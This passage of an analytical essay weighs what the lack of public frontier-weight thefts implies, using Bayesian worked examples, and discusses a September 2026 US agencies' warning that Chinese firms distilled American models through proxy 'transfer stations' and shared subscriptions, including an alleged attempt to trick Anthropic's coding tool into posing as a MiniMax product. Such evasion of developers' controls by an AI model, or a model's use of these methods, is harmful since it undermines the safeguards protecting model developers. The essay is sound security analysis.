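Take someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen frontier weights. If 80% of such thefts would stay hidden, the silence lowers this to about 17%:

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.17

If only 30% of thefts would stay hidden, the belief falls to about 7%. The table also includes a more worried person, who starts at 50%, and a case in which nearly every theft would stay hidden.

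| Share of thefts that would stay hidden | Belief after silence, starting from 20% | Belief after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 49% |
| 80% | 17% | 44% |
| 30% | 7% | 23% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the lack of a public case. They may agree about AI companies and disagree only about how often thefts come to light.

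State thefts probably stay hidden more often than thefts by criminals, who have to sell or publish what they take. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, a 10% chance that criminals have, and an 80% chance that neither has. If 90% of state thefts and 30% of criminal thefts would stay hidden, the lack of a public case lowers the chance of a criminal theft to about 3%, but the chance of a state theft only to about 9.8%. The lack of a public case is therefore decent evidence that criminals haven't taken a frontier model, but very little evidence that states haven't.

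The OpenAI intrusion took more than a year to become public, and a weight theft might too. The lack of a public case is therefore stronger evidence against a theft in 2023 than against one last month. This leaves us with weaker evidence about recent models, which are much more worth stealing.

Even proof that no theft had happened wouldn't show that states are unable to steal weights. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some state could steal them, and a 30% chance that a state with this ability would have used it by now. Learning for certain that nobody had stolen any weights would lower the first estimate only to about 41%. The drop is small because this person already saw a 70% chance that a capable state wouldn't have stolen any yet, perhaps because it had an easier way to get what it wanted.

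### The September 2026 warning about distillation

Distillation is the obvious candidate for an easier way. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

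The companies allegedly sent these requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of middlemen known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The agencies accused MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's coding tool into acting as if it were a MiniMax product. None of these methods required breaking into a server that held weights.

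The agencies judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered it.

Some errors make it harder to rely on the agencies' list for any particular model. The agencies include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download for free. These errors don't refute the central accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already made themselves.

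The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but according to the Interconnects analysis, distillation played a relatively small part in K3 at most. Both could be right that Moonshot used distillation. The two accounts differ on how much it helped, which can't be determined from a list of the models that a company queried.

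China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, which wrote the article. The article doesn't mention MiniMax or StepFun. Later that month, China threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

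### Whether distillation reduces the motive to steal weights

Distillation is cheap compared with a serious intelligence operation. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of the model's answers would cost $150,000, while RAND allows up to $10 million for a standard operation by a leading state. The distiller would also have to pay to train its own model on those answers. At four bytes per token, the answers would take up 40 gigabytes, a hundredth of the illustrative model's size. They would leave as ordinary customer traffic, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't necessarily stop them.

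A state's motive to steal a model depends on how much the theft would add to what distillation already provides. Suppose a state values a frontier model at $100 million and thinks a theft would cost $10 million and have a 20% chance of success. Without distillation, the expected gain is $20 million, so the theft is worth trying. If a distilled model already provides $70 million of the value, a successful theft adds only $30 million. The expected gain falls to $6 million, which is less than the cost.

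A cheaper route such as distillation can reduce the motive for theft, which makes it more plausible that some states haven't tried. But if a state mainly wants the abilities that the developer blocks for the public, distillation might provide only $10 million of the value. The expected gain from a theft is then $18 million, so theft is again worth trying.

Distillation can't copy the weights. The new model learns mostly what its makers thought to ask about and may be much worse at everything else. If the original refuses to help with a cyberattack, the new model learns little from those refusals about how to carry one out. Outsiders can't distil a model that a company uses only internally, because they can't get answers from it. Such models may be the most attractive ones to a state that cares about military or intelligence uses.

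Stealing the weights would get around all these limits. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a government approval system for frontier models, calls having a model's weights functionally equivalent to having trained it. This is a slight overstatement, because a thief still may not know how to train the next model. But the thief would have all the stolen model's abilities and could remove its safeguards with further training.

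The developer can also act against distillation while it is happening. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Companies can close accounts too, although Martindale notes that it is harder to stop another developer from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. Neither measure works against someone who is running stolen weights.

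Distillation may also make a real theft harder to recognise. One of the few outward signs of a successful theft would be a foreign developer improving faster than its chips and staff should allow. Observers who saw this today would probably attribute it to distillation, and they would usually be right. A state that passed a stolen model's abilities on to its companies could count on observers to make the same assumption.

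If states haven't tried to steal weights because they can use distillation instead, we can infer little from their restraint about how well companies guard the weights. That restraint might also end, because American companies are trying to block distillation. Every success makes the weights more attractive to a state that has been getting most of what it wanted by training on the models' answers.
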